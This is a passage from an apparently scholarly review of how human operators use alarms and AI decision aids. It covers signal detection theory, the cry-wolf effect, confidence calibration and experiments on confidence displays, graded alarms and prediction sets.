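So far, the reviewer has applied one standard to every flag. An operator who also sees unflagged cases should apply one standard to flagged cases and another to unflagged ones, as Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explain in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. They use signal detection theory, which treats the operator and the aid as detectors that each receive a noisy measurement, higher on average when the danger is real. A detector's ability, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between its average measurement when the danger is real and its average when it is not. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.76.

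In one example, the operator and the aid both have a d′ of 1, half of all cases are real, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a scale where harmless cases average −0.5 and real ones +0.5, an unaided operator should act on anything above −0.69. The cut-off should drop to −1.32 after an alert and rise to 0.31 when the aid is silent.

The best gap between the two cut-offs depends only on the classifier's error rates. In the 10,000-case example, the classifier is 18 times as likely to flag a real case as a harmless one, and about a tenth as likely to leave a real case unflagged as a harmless one. An operator should therefore require evidence 171 times as strong to act on an unflagged case as to act on a flagged one.

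Even perfect use of an aid often brings little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d′ that the pair could reach:

| Operator's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best possible d′ together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 |

Two equal detectors could reach 1.41 if the operator saw the aid's score instead of a yes or no. The calculation assumes their errors are independent, and Meyer and Kuchar point out that overlapping information would reduce the benefit further.

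Using an aid badly can lower an operator's performance by more than using it well would raise it. An operator who trusts a weak aid too much does worse than with no aid, and one who trusts a strong aid too little does worse than the aid alone. The danger is greatest when the operator and the aid differ widely in ability. In the earlier experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones.

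### More flags, less time for each

In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has about five minutes per flag if there are 95 flags, or 49 seconds if there are 585. Detecting 95% of real cases took about 5,300 flags in the last section, so a rule requiring that detection rate would leave the reviewer about five seconds per flag.

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured how workload affected people's accuracy in a simulated radar task. Volunteers had two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects as hostile or not by following a decision tree, which took about 12 seconds per object. Someone who followed the tree correctly would detect 87% of hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6% of the others as hostile. The results roughly fitted a simple model in which people classify ten objects properly and label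 any others at random. With 15 objects, that model gives a detection rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

Part of this decline came from the design, because the computer randomly labelled whatever the volunteers left unfinished. But the researchers discarded data from 10 of the 28 volunteers for completing less than 55% of the tasks, so the results may understate how badly some people cope. In a second experiment, a program labelled most of the objects and referred a few to the volunteer. Referring the objects on which a person's judgment would help most worked better than referring a similar number at random.

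The best threshold also depends on what happens to flags that nobody has time to read. *Constraint Migration* (2026), a mathematical model of cybersecurity alerts, covers the case where nobody investigates them. Once reviewers are at capacity, extra alerts don't help them find more real threats if the share of real ones stays constant, and they find fewer if that share falls. Lowering a threshold normally reduces the share. With the 10,000-case classifier, a reviewer who can read only 95 flags would see 41 real cases at the strict setting, but about 15 at the loose one if the flags came up in random order. Sorting them by score would bring the number back to 41.

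The right threshold therefore changes with staffing. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) calculates that a hospital with a fixed threshold would need roughly 67% more nurse capacity to match the results of the best threshold. When plenty of nurses are available, a fixed threshold can be too strict and leave some of their time unused.

Another way to save time is to set two thresholds and send only the cases between them to a person, as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, acting on the 25 strongest flags without review would lower the total harm in the example from 162 to 150, because the reviewer would have rejected four real cases among them to remove four or five false alarms. This argument fails when a false alarm is the worse mistake, as when the decision is whether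 to strike a person.

### Compliance, reliance and crying wolf

In the models above, the operator's habits are fixed, but in practice operators change them as they learn how an alarm behaves. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, introduced the distinction between compliance, which is acting when a warning comes on, and reliance, which is assuming there is no hazard when it is off. With a cockpit warning light for carburettor ice, false alarms give the pilot reason to ignore the light when it comes on, and misses give the pilot reason to check for ice when it is off. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so it tends to weaken compliance and strengthen reliance.

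Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots who had to keep a cursor on a target while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. At the higher threshold, the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alerts. At the lower one, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alerts. The pilots complied less at the lower threshold, but they detected conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms can be worth having. But more than half of the aircraft were real conflicts, so 72% of the alerts were still correct at the lower threshold.

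Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that when real dangers are rare, as they usually are, even very sensitive detectors often have a low positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct). Designers tend to lower it further by choosing low thresholds, because they consider misses worse than false alarms. Operators then respond less to alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

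Some of this discounting is reasonable, since only 15.4% of the flags in the 10,000-case example are real. But operators can easily come to believe that the share is even lower, because nearly one in five will find that their first ten flags are all false.

Incentives can have the same effect. An operator with no other information does better to ignore every flag if, for them, a miss is less than 5.5 times as bad as a wasted response. A hospital would put the ratio far higher, but a nurse who loses time to every false alarm and seldom hears about the misses may act as though it were below 5.5. Meyer and Kuchar exclude this possibility by assuming that the operator weighs misses against false alarms as the organisation does.

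In the extreme case, operators abandon the alarms. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who faced thousands of statistical alerts a day and went back to inspecting data by hand, guided by intuition and news reports. They also could not tell whether a day with few alerts meant that there were few public health problems or that the system was miscalibrated.

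### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

A confidence display could help by showing which outputs deserve attention. How much it helps depends on the system's metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. One measure, which works like the area under an ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Metacognitive sensitivity differs from calibration. A system that marks every answer 66% and is right 66% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to accept.

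Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, showed that a less accurate AI can help a person make better decisions than a more accurate one. Suppose a person working alone is right 55% of the time. One AI is right 66% of the time, but its confidence doesn't indicate when it is right, so the person does best by always following it, which gives 66% accuracy. A second AI is right only 55% of the time, but its confidence is high exactly when it is right. In every 100 cases, the person can accept the AI's 55 high-confidence answers and judge the other 45 alone, getting about 25 of those right, for an overall accuracy of about 80%.

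In the general model, the person follows the AI when its chance of being right, given its confidence, is higher than their own. The team's accuracy is then:

team accuracy = (share of cases the person decides × the person's accuracy) + share of cases in which the person follows the AI and it is right

Better separation raises the total by moving the AI's wrong answers into the cases that the person decides. It makes no difference when the person is only guessing, because it is then always best to follow the AI, and the total depends only on the AI's accuracy.

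An experiment with 110 people supported the result. They watched moving dots and judged which colour was most common, first alone and then with advice from an AI. When the AI was right 66% of the time, their final accuracy was 67% if its confidence was uninformative and 78% if the separation was 99%. They also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had the same 99% separation.

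The participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could find out how well the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy. Many operators get no such feedback. The model also assumes that people do as well on the cases where the AI does badly as they do on other cases. If those 45 cases were also hard for the person in the example, who got only 40% of them right, the total would fall from 80% to 73%.

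### Calibrating confidence to the operator's own

Even a well-calibrated figure can mislead a sensible operator who combines it with their own judgment, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Suppose a program shows a 50% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 50 of them are ill. The doctor is moderately suspicious about 50 of the patients, of whom 35 are ill. She is strongly suspicious about the other 50, perhaps because of a striking but harmless sign, and only 15 of those are ill. If treatment is worthwhile above 50%, she should treat only the first group. But no reasonable doctor would treat the patients she suspects less and withhold treatment from those she suspects more when the program shows the same figure for both.

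The proof shows that such situations can exist, but not how common they are. The remedy is to make the program's confidence "human-aligned", so that the chance of a case being real never falls when both the program's confidence and the operator's rise. One way is to calibrate the program separately for each level of the operator's confidence. The doctor would then see 70% for the first group and 30% for the second. She would have to record her own confidence before seeing the program's, and the developers would need enough past cases at every level.

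Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also examined existing data on four tasks, such as recognising cities and detecting sarcasm. People who had the classifier's advice outperformed the classifier alone on only one task, the one with the best alignment. Since the tasks differed in many other ways, this is weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) report a follow-up experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then could revise the guess after seeing an AI's confidence. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When the first guess was poor, people in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess. Recalibrating the AI to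 the participants' confidence, which a developer could do in practice, improved decisions by only about 2 points.

Alignment may also make a system easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) proved in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that, with perfect alignment, the best policy is to use one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of the operator's own confidence. An operator with five levels of confidence, using a display with 100 levels, would have five cut-offs to learn. Without alignment, the right decision could differ for each of the 500 combinations.

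The analysis so far assumes that the program doesn't change the operator's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed. Most of those whose calibration worsened had become more overconfident, and they then accepted the AI's correct answers less often. If this effect carries over from one case to the next, a program calibrated to radiologists' confidence before they started using it would need recalibrating after they had worked with it for a while.

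## Experiments on showing operators a confidence figure

In theory, a confidence figure improves decisions if it separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones and the operator can do something useful with the doubtful ones. Experiments testing this have produced conflicting results. Some compare decisions made with and without a confidence figure. Others show every participant a figure and vary whether it matches the system's accuracy, which tests how people react to the figure but not whether they would do better without it.

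### Confidence that misleads

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a suggested answer with a label in words, which described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the advice rather than using a real AI, and made it right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study got only about 26% right, so the advice was still likely to be more accurate than the participants.

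On eight puzzles, the confidence label was high when the advice was right or low when it was wrong. Accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice. On seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The other five puzzles had the medium label.

Fregosi and colleagues found that misleading labels made people more likely to accept wrong advice and, to a greater extent, to reject right advice. Their index of automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. It was 0.14 when the label fitted and 0.46 when it misled. A matching index for rejecting right advice, a form of automation neglect, rose from 0.54 to 6.29.

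The researchers call the fitting labels "well-calibrated", but calibration normally describes many cases, not a single answer. Over the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven, so it was almost worthless as a guide. People relied on it anyway, and much of the gap between 20 points and 2 follows from that, because trusting confident advice helps on the puzzles where that advice is right.

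The experiment had no group that saw advice without a label, so it cannot show whether the labels helped or harmed overall. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with only seven or eight of each kind, so some of the gap could come from differences between the puzzles.

The participants' ratings would not have revealed the problem. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they gave high-confidence advice an average of 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Advice with fitting labels averaged 2.21 and advice with misleading labels 2.09, a much smaller difference. A hospital that asked its staff which of two systems was more useful might therefore choose the one that displayed higher confidence.

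### Confidence shown and confidence hidden

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared students who saw a program's confidence with students who did not. On each of 200 simulated missions, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the screen also showed whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%, which matched how often the program was right at each level. After every mission, all the students learned whether they and the program had been right.

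The two groups did not differ detectably in accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students who saw the confidence information clearly used it. When the program was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right. Their willingness to agree, which signal detection theory calls the cut-off, differed between the two confidence levels by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, a large effect. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change.

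Showing the students how the program had arrived at its recommendation did help. The screen now included which conditions along the route the program had considered, so a student could notice that it had overlooked the rain. This improved the students' ability to distinguish right from wrong advice by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, because they accepted more of the right advice. They caught no more of the wrong advice than before.

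Earlier laboratory experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, reviewed by Tatasciore and colleagues, also found no benefit. People judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange dots, with advice from an automated aid. They used the advice no better when the aid displayed its certainty, whether as a rating, odds or a percentage.

The best-known positive result comes from aviation. In McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the program's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working,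 and they estimated the program's accuracy more precisely. The experiment was small, with 15 pilots in each group, but it tested professional pilots and measured icing stalls, which kill people in real flights.

The drawback, according to Tatasciore and colleagues, was that many of the pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

A single figure for the whole system can also help operators who would otherwise have to guess. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, Bryant (2009) summarises experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on a friend-or-foe aid for infantry. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal to the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

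Participants struggled to estimate how reliable the aid was, and some trusted it much more or less than it deserved. Telling them its true reliability led them to rely on it appropriately. The researchers judged this by comparing each person's readiness to shoot with the readiness that would have been best, given how common enemies were and how serious each kind of error was. Bryant describes the people only as participants, so they may not have been soldiers.

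In one experiment, knowing the overall reliability was better than guessing. In the other, which used an icing simulator, seeing an updated figure was better than knowing only the overall reliability.

### Confidence that people set aside

Making a confidence figure more accurate does not necessarily change how people act on it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 American online workers 20 rain forecasts each and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers, using a program that predicted whether each borrower would repay. After each decision, the workers learned the outcome. Calibration cut the program's expected calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But the workers trusted the calibrated probabilities no more than the uncalibrated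 ones, and their actions followed both about equally closely.

People's actions followed the displayed figures more closely after a further adjustment. It was based on prospect theory, in which people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If people act on a displayed 90% as though it meant 80%, the adjusted program displays 90% when the true chance is 80%, so the display is deliberately miscalibrated. The adjustment also pushes figures towards 0% and 100%, and this wider spread can by itself strengthen the correlation between figures and actions.

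This is weak evidence that calibration does not matter. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the displayed probability and people's actions, not whether their decisions were good. The calibration method never reverses the order of two forecasts, and a correlation depends largely on order, so the correlation could stay almost the same even if people made much better decisions. The errors being corrected were also modest. The overconfident classifier in the earlier example displayed 90% for cases with a 30% chance of being real, and correcting an error that large might well change what people do.

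In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams that each included two AI programs. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw each program's answer with a confidence percentage and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what the players relied on when they revised an answer:

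| What the revision relied on | Share of decisions | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two programs | 54.8% | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| A program's confidence figure | 2.2% | 52.3% |

Different people had built the programs, and their percentages were not comparable. On one question, a program answered "carbon" with 93% confidence while its partner correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. On another, a team correctly chose an answer marked 80% over one marked 95% because the explanation for the 80% answer cited the text of the question. Since this was a tournament and not a controlled comparison, the reasons players gave aloud may not have been their actual reasons, and the figures may have influenced them without anyone mentioning it.

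*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people seemed to resist an AI's confident verdicts. Each of 373 participants judged ten written statements about events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. They saw each statement beside a verdict from a fictitious AI, which was right either 54% or 89% of the time. The verdict appeared on a slider from −50 (certain lie) to +50 (certain truth), and participants answered on an identical slider. When the AI called a statement a lie, participants placed it an average of 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI had. When the AI called a statement true, they placed it an average of 5 points closer to the lie end. For accusations, the gap grew as the AI's confidence rose.

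The slider itself could produce this pattern. Suppose someone ignores the AI and rates every statement +25 because they believe most people tell the truth. Their rating is 30 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 70 points from a confident one at −45, but it is 20 points from a truthful verdict at either +5 or +45. Distance then rises with confidence for accusations and stays the same for truthful verdicts, which is what Loconte and colleagues found when they ignored the direction of the difference. The experiment therefore does not establish that high confidence discouraged people from following the AI.

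The same paper has firmer evidence that people who saw the scores of the more accurate AI would have done better to copy its verdicts. The AI's scores had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, but the people's judgments reached only 0.76.

### Why the results differ

Calibration alone does not explain which displays helped. In the vehicle experiment, the confidence levels were accurate and the students knew what they meant, but the information did not help them. The icing program differed in how far its accuracy fell, from 89% at high confidence to 25% at low confidence, according to Tatasciore and colleagues.

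The next table compares two simple strategies for each system, assuming that high and low confidence are equally common, as they were in the vehicle experiment, and that there are only two options, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right choice.

| | Right at high confidence | Right at low confidence | Accuracy from accepting all advice | Accuracy from rejecting all low-confidence advice |
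|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle program | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Icing program | 89% | 25% | 57% | 82% |

On these assumptions, the pilots would gain 25 points from their habit of rejecting low-confidence advice. The students would have lost 10 points from the same habit, because advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than its opposite.

Most systems that choose between two answers should resemble the vehicle program, because a calibrated program would not recommend an answer with a 25% chance of being right when it could recommend the other one. But many flags from a system that looks for rare dangers are probably false, and in the 10,000-case example the chance that a flag is real ranges from 10% to 80%. Showing operators that chance would help them distinguish flags that call for different responses, so a confidence display is more useful there than in the vehicle task.

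The operator's own ability matters as much, because judging the doubtful cases personally improves results only if the operator is right about them more often than the system. In the vehicle experiment, half the missions had low-confidence advice. A student who judged those missions with 70% accuracy would gain 5 points overall, and one who only guessed would lose 5. This may be why showing the program's reasoning helped when showing its confidence did not, since the reasoning gave students something to check and the confidence level only indicated that checking was worthwhile.

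Other experiments fit this account. According to Nizri and colleagues, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence figures helped people adjust their trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions, which depended partly on whether the person knew things the model did not. Untrained people detect lies about as well as chance, so those in the lie-detection experiment could add little to a good AI. The trivia players could add a lot, and their final answers were right more often than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two programs' answers. The pilots could see how the aircraft responded and change course.

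Feedback cannot be the main explanation, because the students received it after every mission and still did not benefit. Feedback does affect whether people use a figure at all. Nizri and colleagues included a group who saw the adjusted probabilities with outcomes drawn at random, and they followed the figures significantly less in their actions. The trivia players also learned over the tournament, and the rate at which they picked the right program when their two programs disagreed rose from 27% to 75%. The published procedure for the logic puzzles includes no feedback, so participants had little chance to discover that the labels were nearly useless.

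Feedback seems to work best when the confidence figure is informative enough to be worth learning to use, as in the experiment by Li and Steyvers, where the more informative figure almost perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. The students also had feedback, but the best way to use their figure was barely different from ignoring it.

The best-supported of the three explanations combines the operator's ability on the doubtful cases with how much worse the system's advice is on them. The support is indirect because it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and displays.

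Workload may also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments where graded alarms helped, people were doing a second task at the same time. Someone with no time to check every alarm may gain more from knowing which ones to check.

### The operator's own confidence

A displayed figure can also change how sure operators are of their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns*, discussed in the last section, found that people's confidence moved towards the AI's. Loconte and colleagues review earlier research that found the same influence, which lasted after people had stopped working with the AI.

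An operator's confidence can mislead other people if the displayed figure has already influenced it. Suppose a radiologist is 60% sure that a mammogram shows cancer, sees a program's figure of 90% and becomes 80% sure. A colleague who treats the 80% and the 90% as independent opinions counts the program's figure twice. Recording the operator's confidence before the figure appears, as Fregosi and colleagues did in their experiment, avoids this double counting.

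A program's agreement with its users can have a similar effect even without a confidence figure. Gor and colleagues found that when a trivia team was wrong and a program gave the right answer, the team failed to switch to it only 3.9% of the time. When one program repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The first program's agreement apparently made players too sure of their wrong answer to accept the right one.

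People also discount the machine when they are very confident in themselves. In the lie-detection experiment, participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies gave answers further from its verdicts (correlation 0.34). Those working with the 89% model were almost certainly wrong to think they were better than it.

### From volunteers to trained operators

Trained operators probably share the tendency to rely on high-confidence advice and resist low-confidence advice. It appeared in students who knew exactly what the confidence levels meant, in members of the public who did not, and in the instructor pilots' accounts of how they had used the icing program. The trivia experts are an exception, but they could compare a second program's answer and had seen the programs make high-confidence mistakes.

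Expertise offers limited protection against wrong advice. *Do as AI say* describes an experiment in which physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Diagnoses were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. This supports the general concern about misleading advice, but the experiment did not vary a stated level of confidence, so it does not show how much a figure of 90% would add to the effect.

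The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The puzzle advice was wrong half the time and the vehicle advice a quarter of the time, so participants had constant practice in doubting it. A baggage screener or radiologist may see hundreds of harmless cases for each dangerous one, so the value of a confidence figure depends on how well it sorts a long list of mostly false flags. All mistakes were also equally bad in both tasks. A radiologist who thinks a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy should investigate many low-confidence flags, and tending to dismiss them would do more harm than the accuracy figures indicate.

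Trained operators also have expectations about what they will see. In a separate experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. When their instructions warned of a threat, they reported more hostile soldiers and misidentified friendly or neutral ones slightly more often. When they had no reason to expect an enemy, they were less confident even in correct identifications. A crew on alert may therefore interpret the same 70% confidence figure differently from a crew expecting no threat, a difference that an experiment with logic puzzles cannot measure.

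## Experiments on how confidence is drawn and where marks appear

Designers can show a system's confidence in several ways, such as a number, a blurred icon, an amber light or a plain box around the object. In experiments that kept the underlying information the same or nearly the same, replacing numbers with pictures has usually made little difference. The number of confidence grades and the position of the cut-offs between them have mattered more.

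### Numbers and pictures

Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested icons that showed uncertainty about whether a radar contact was hostile or friendly, by degrading the symbol or blending the two identities. Participants could sort and rank these icons by how uncertain they looked. They then identified contacts on a simulated radar screen using one of three displays: degraded icons with a numerical probability, ordinary icons with a probability, or degraded icons alone. Participants who saw only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest.

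Later experiments had similar results. *Displaying Uncertainty* (2005), by Bisantz and colleagues, reports few differences in performance between display formats, but people did better when the display distinguished more levels of uncertainty. The experiments by Bartlett and McCarley described in the last section also found no advantage for any one format.

Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, used a missile-defence game in which players decided whether to destroy objects moving towards a city. Each icon's transparency showed how uncertain the object's identity was, and some versions added a numerical label. The labels had little effect, and players did best when they could switch between displays. When either form of display showed the probabilities, players fired at objects that were farther from the city and less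 likely to be missiles. They seem to have accepted more doubt so that they could act earlier. That may be sensible in the game, but it would be dangerous if some of the objects were airliners.

Pictures may suit spatial tasks better than other tasks. Kirschenbaum (2014) points out that identifying radar contacts and locating a submarine are both spatial tasks, and that the displays that helped were also spatial. A blurred icon also keeps the operator's eyes on the contact. A hospital's sepsis score, however, has no position on a map for a picture to match.

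### Soldiers with a threat bar

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) put 36 active-duty American soldiers in a virtual street, where a figure in uniform walked towards them from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldiers had to call the figure friend or enemy from its camouflage while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. A box always surrounded the figure. In some blocks of trials, the soldiers also saw a threat estimate above it, ranging from certain friend to certain enemy, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots.

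The researchers expected the estimates to improve accuracy and the dots to work best, because people often understand "eight out of ten" better than a percentage. Among the 29 soldiers analysed, they found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, but the pattern of errors did change. When the camouflage pattern was clear and the target was nearby, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy, so their "enemy" calls were wrong less often than their "friendly" calls. For distant targets, that caution disappeared when the threat estimate was on the screen.

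| Display, for distant targets in clear camouflage | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friendly" calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the target well. If so, they trusted it more when it was less accurate, because the simulated estimate improved as the target approached. A soldier who trusts a wrong "enemy" estimate may kill a friend.

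The evidence for this shift is at most suggestive. The margin of error for wrong "enemy" calls ran from 6% to 34% with the box alone and from 20% to 47% with the dots, so the ranges overlap widely. Even with the box alone, the gap between the two kinds of error at long range was barely distinguishable from zero. The box also didn't show any information about identity, so the experiment tests the effect of adding an estimate as much as the effect of how the estimate is drawn. Only the bar and the dots showed the same information, and they produced similar results.

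### Colours and lists of answers

Showing a score as a colour loses detail, and the result can depend on where one colour changes to the next. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people, about half of them students, to answer ten customer emails by picking one of eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies and showed either a decimal score or a traffic light beside each. On two of the emails, it ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

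| Score and colour of the wrong first reply | Score and colour of the right second reply | Correct with numbers | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 66% | 88% |

On one email, the red light apparently put people off a reply that still had a fair chance of being right. On another, both replies had yellow lights, which meant people should choose for themselves, while the wrong reply had the higher number. Over all ten emails, the groups were almost level, at 92% correct with numbers and 91% with lights, and their workload did not differ significantly. Two emails are weak evidence for any rule about colours, particularly as the groups also differed on a third email for reasons the researchers could not explain. Still, moving the boundary between yellow and red from, say, 0.3 to 0.2 would have changed the light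 people saw on the first email without changing the AI.

The AI in that experiment always listed all eight replies. Conformal prediction, the method mentioned earlier, produces a shorter list, called a prediction set, with only the answers needed to reach a chosen coverage, such as 95%. It builds the set in three steps, which Aaron Roth set out at the National Academies workshop:

1. The developer takes labelled cases that the classifier did not train on and records how badly its output fitted the true label of each. A simple measure is 100% minus the score it gave that label.
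2. The developer finds the value that 95% of these cases do not exceed. Suppose it is 90%.
3. For a new case, the program lists every label that fits at least that well. Here, that means every label with a score of 10% or more.

The next table applies this to three imaginary drone images and compares it with a program that draws a labelled box only when a score reaches 50%.

| Civilian lorry | Military lorry | Bus | Box at 50% | Prediction set |
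|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 1% | Civilian lorry | Civilian lorry |
| 51% | 45% | 4% | Civilian lorry | Civilian lorry, military lorry |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | None | Civilian lorry, military lorry, bus |

The box looks identical on the first two images. The prediction set lists the answers the doubt lies between, and a longer list means more doubt. Requiring 99% coverage instead of 95% would make the lists longer.

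The 95% is an average over all the sets, but an operator could easily misread it as the chance that a set with one label is right. Suppose 50 of every 100 images produce a single label, and all five sets that omit the true answer are among those 50. A single label is then right only 90% of the time. Developers can calibrate separately for different groups of cases, and Roth described an algorithm that aims for 95% coverage within each of several overlapping groups. Prediction sets are also of limited use when there are only two possible answers. If a set contains both "friend" and "enemy", the operator learns that the program could not rule out either answer, but not which is more likely.

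In the customer-service experiment, when the first reply in the list was wrong, between 66% and 96% of participants still found the right one below it. But everyone saw a list, so the experiment did not test whether people would have done worse with a single suggestion.

### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alarm that also indicated how likely the danger was, now usually called a likelihood alarm. People tracked a moving target while monitoring four numbers for signs of a problem, and a simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of one. The likelihood display could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their load, but the experiment had only four participants.

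Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin later ran larger experiments in a simulated chemical plant. In one, reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students had to order chemicals, which involved subtracting three-digit numbers, and repair containers whose contents were faulty. They could not inspect the containers, so they had to rely on a light, and they had five seconds to respond. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and every system gave alerts for 68 and a green light for the other 32. The systems differed only in how they coloured the alerts, and the students knew how often each colour was right.

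| Alarm | Light | Times shown | Share really faulty | Times students acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades of alert | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades of alert | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with one, and fewer still with three. They improved because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, though a miss is the worse error in most life-and-death settings.

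More information explains only part of the benefit of adding grades. The students lost two points for either kind of mistake, so the best rule was to act only when a container was more likely than not to be faulty. With the on-or-off alarm, that meant ignoring every red light, which would have produced about 29 wrong decisions. The students instead acted on just over half the red lights, which should produce about 35, since they could not tell one red light from another. With two grades, the best rule gives 17 wrong decisions, and the students' behaviour implies about 22. With three grades, the best possible result is still 17, because an amber light was right exactly half the time, but the students' behaviour implies about 18. The third grade therefore offered nothing to someone who already followed the best rule, but it helped the students because they responded more consistently to the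 lights.

People often respond to an alarm at about the rate it is right, a habit called probability matching. This is a poor strategy when they cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Grading alarms reduces the harm by creating groups of alarms that people nearly always act on or nearly always ignore.

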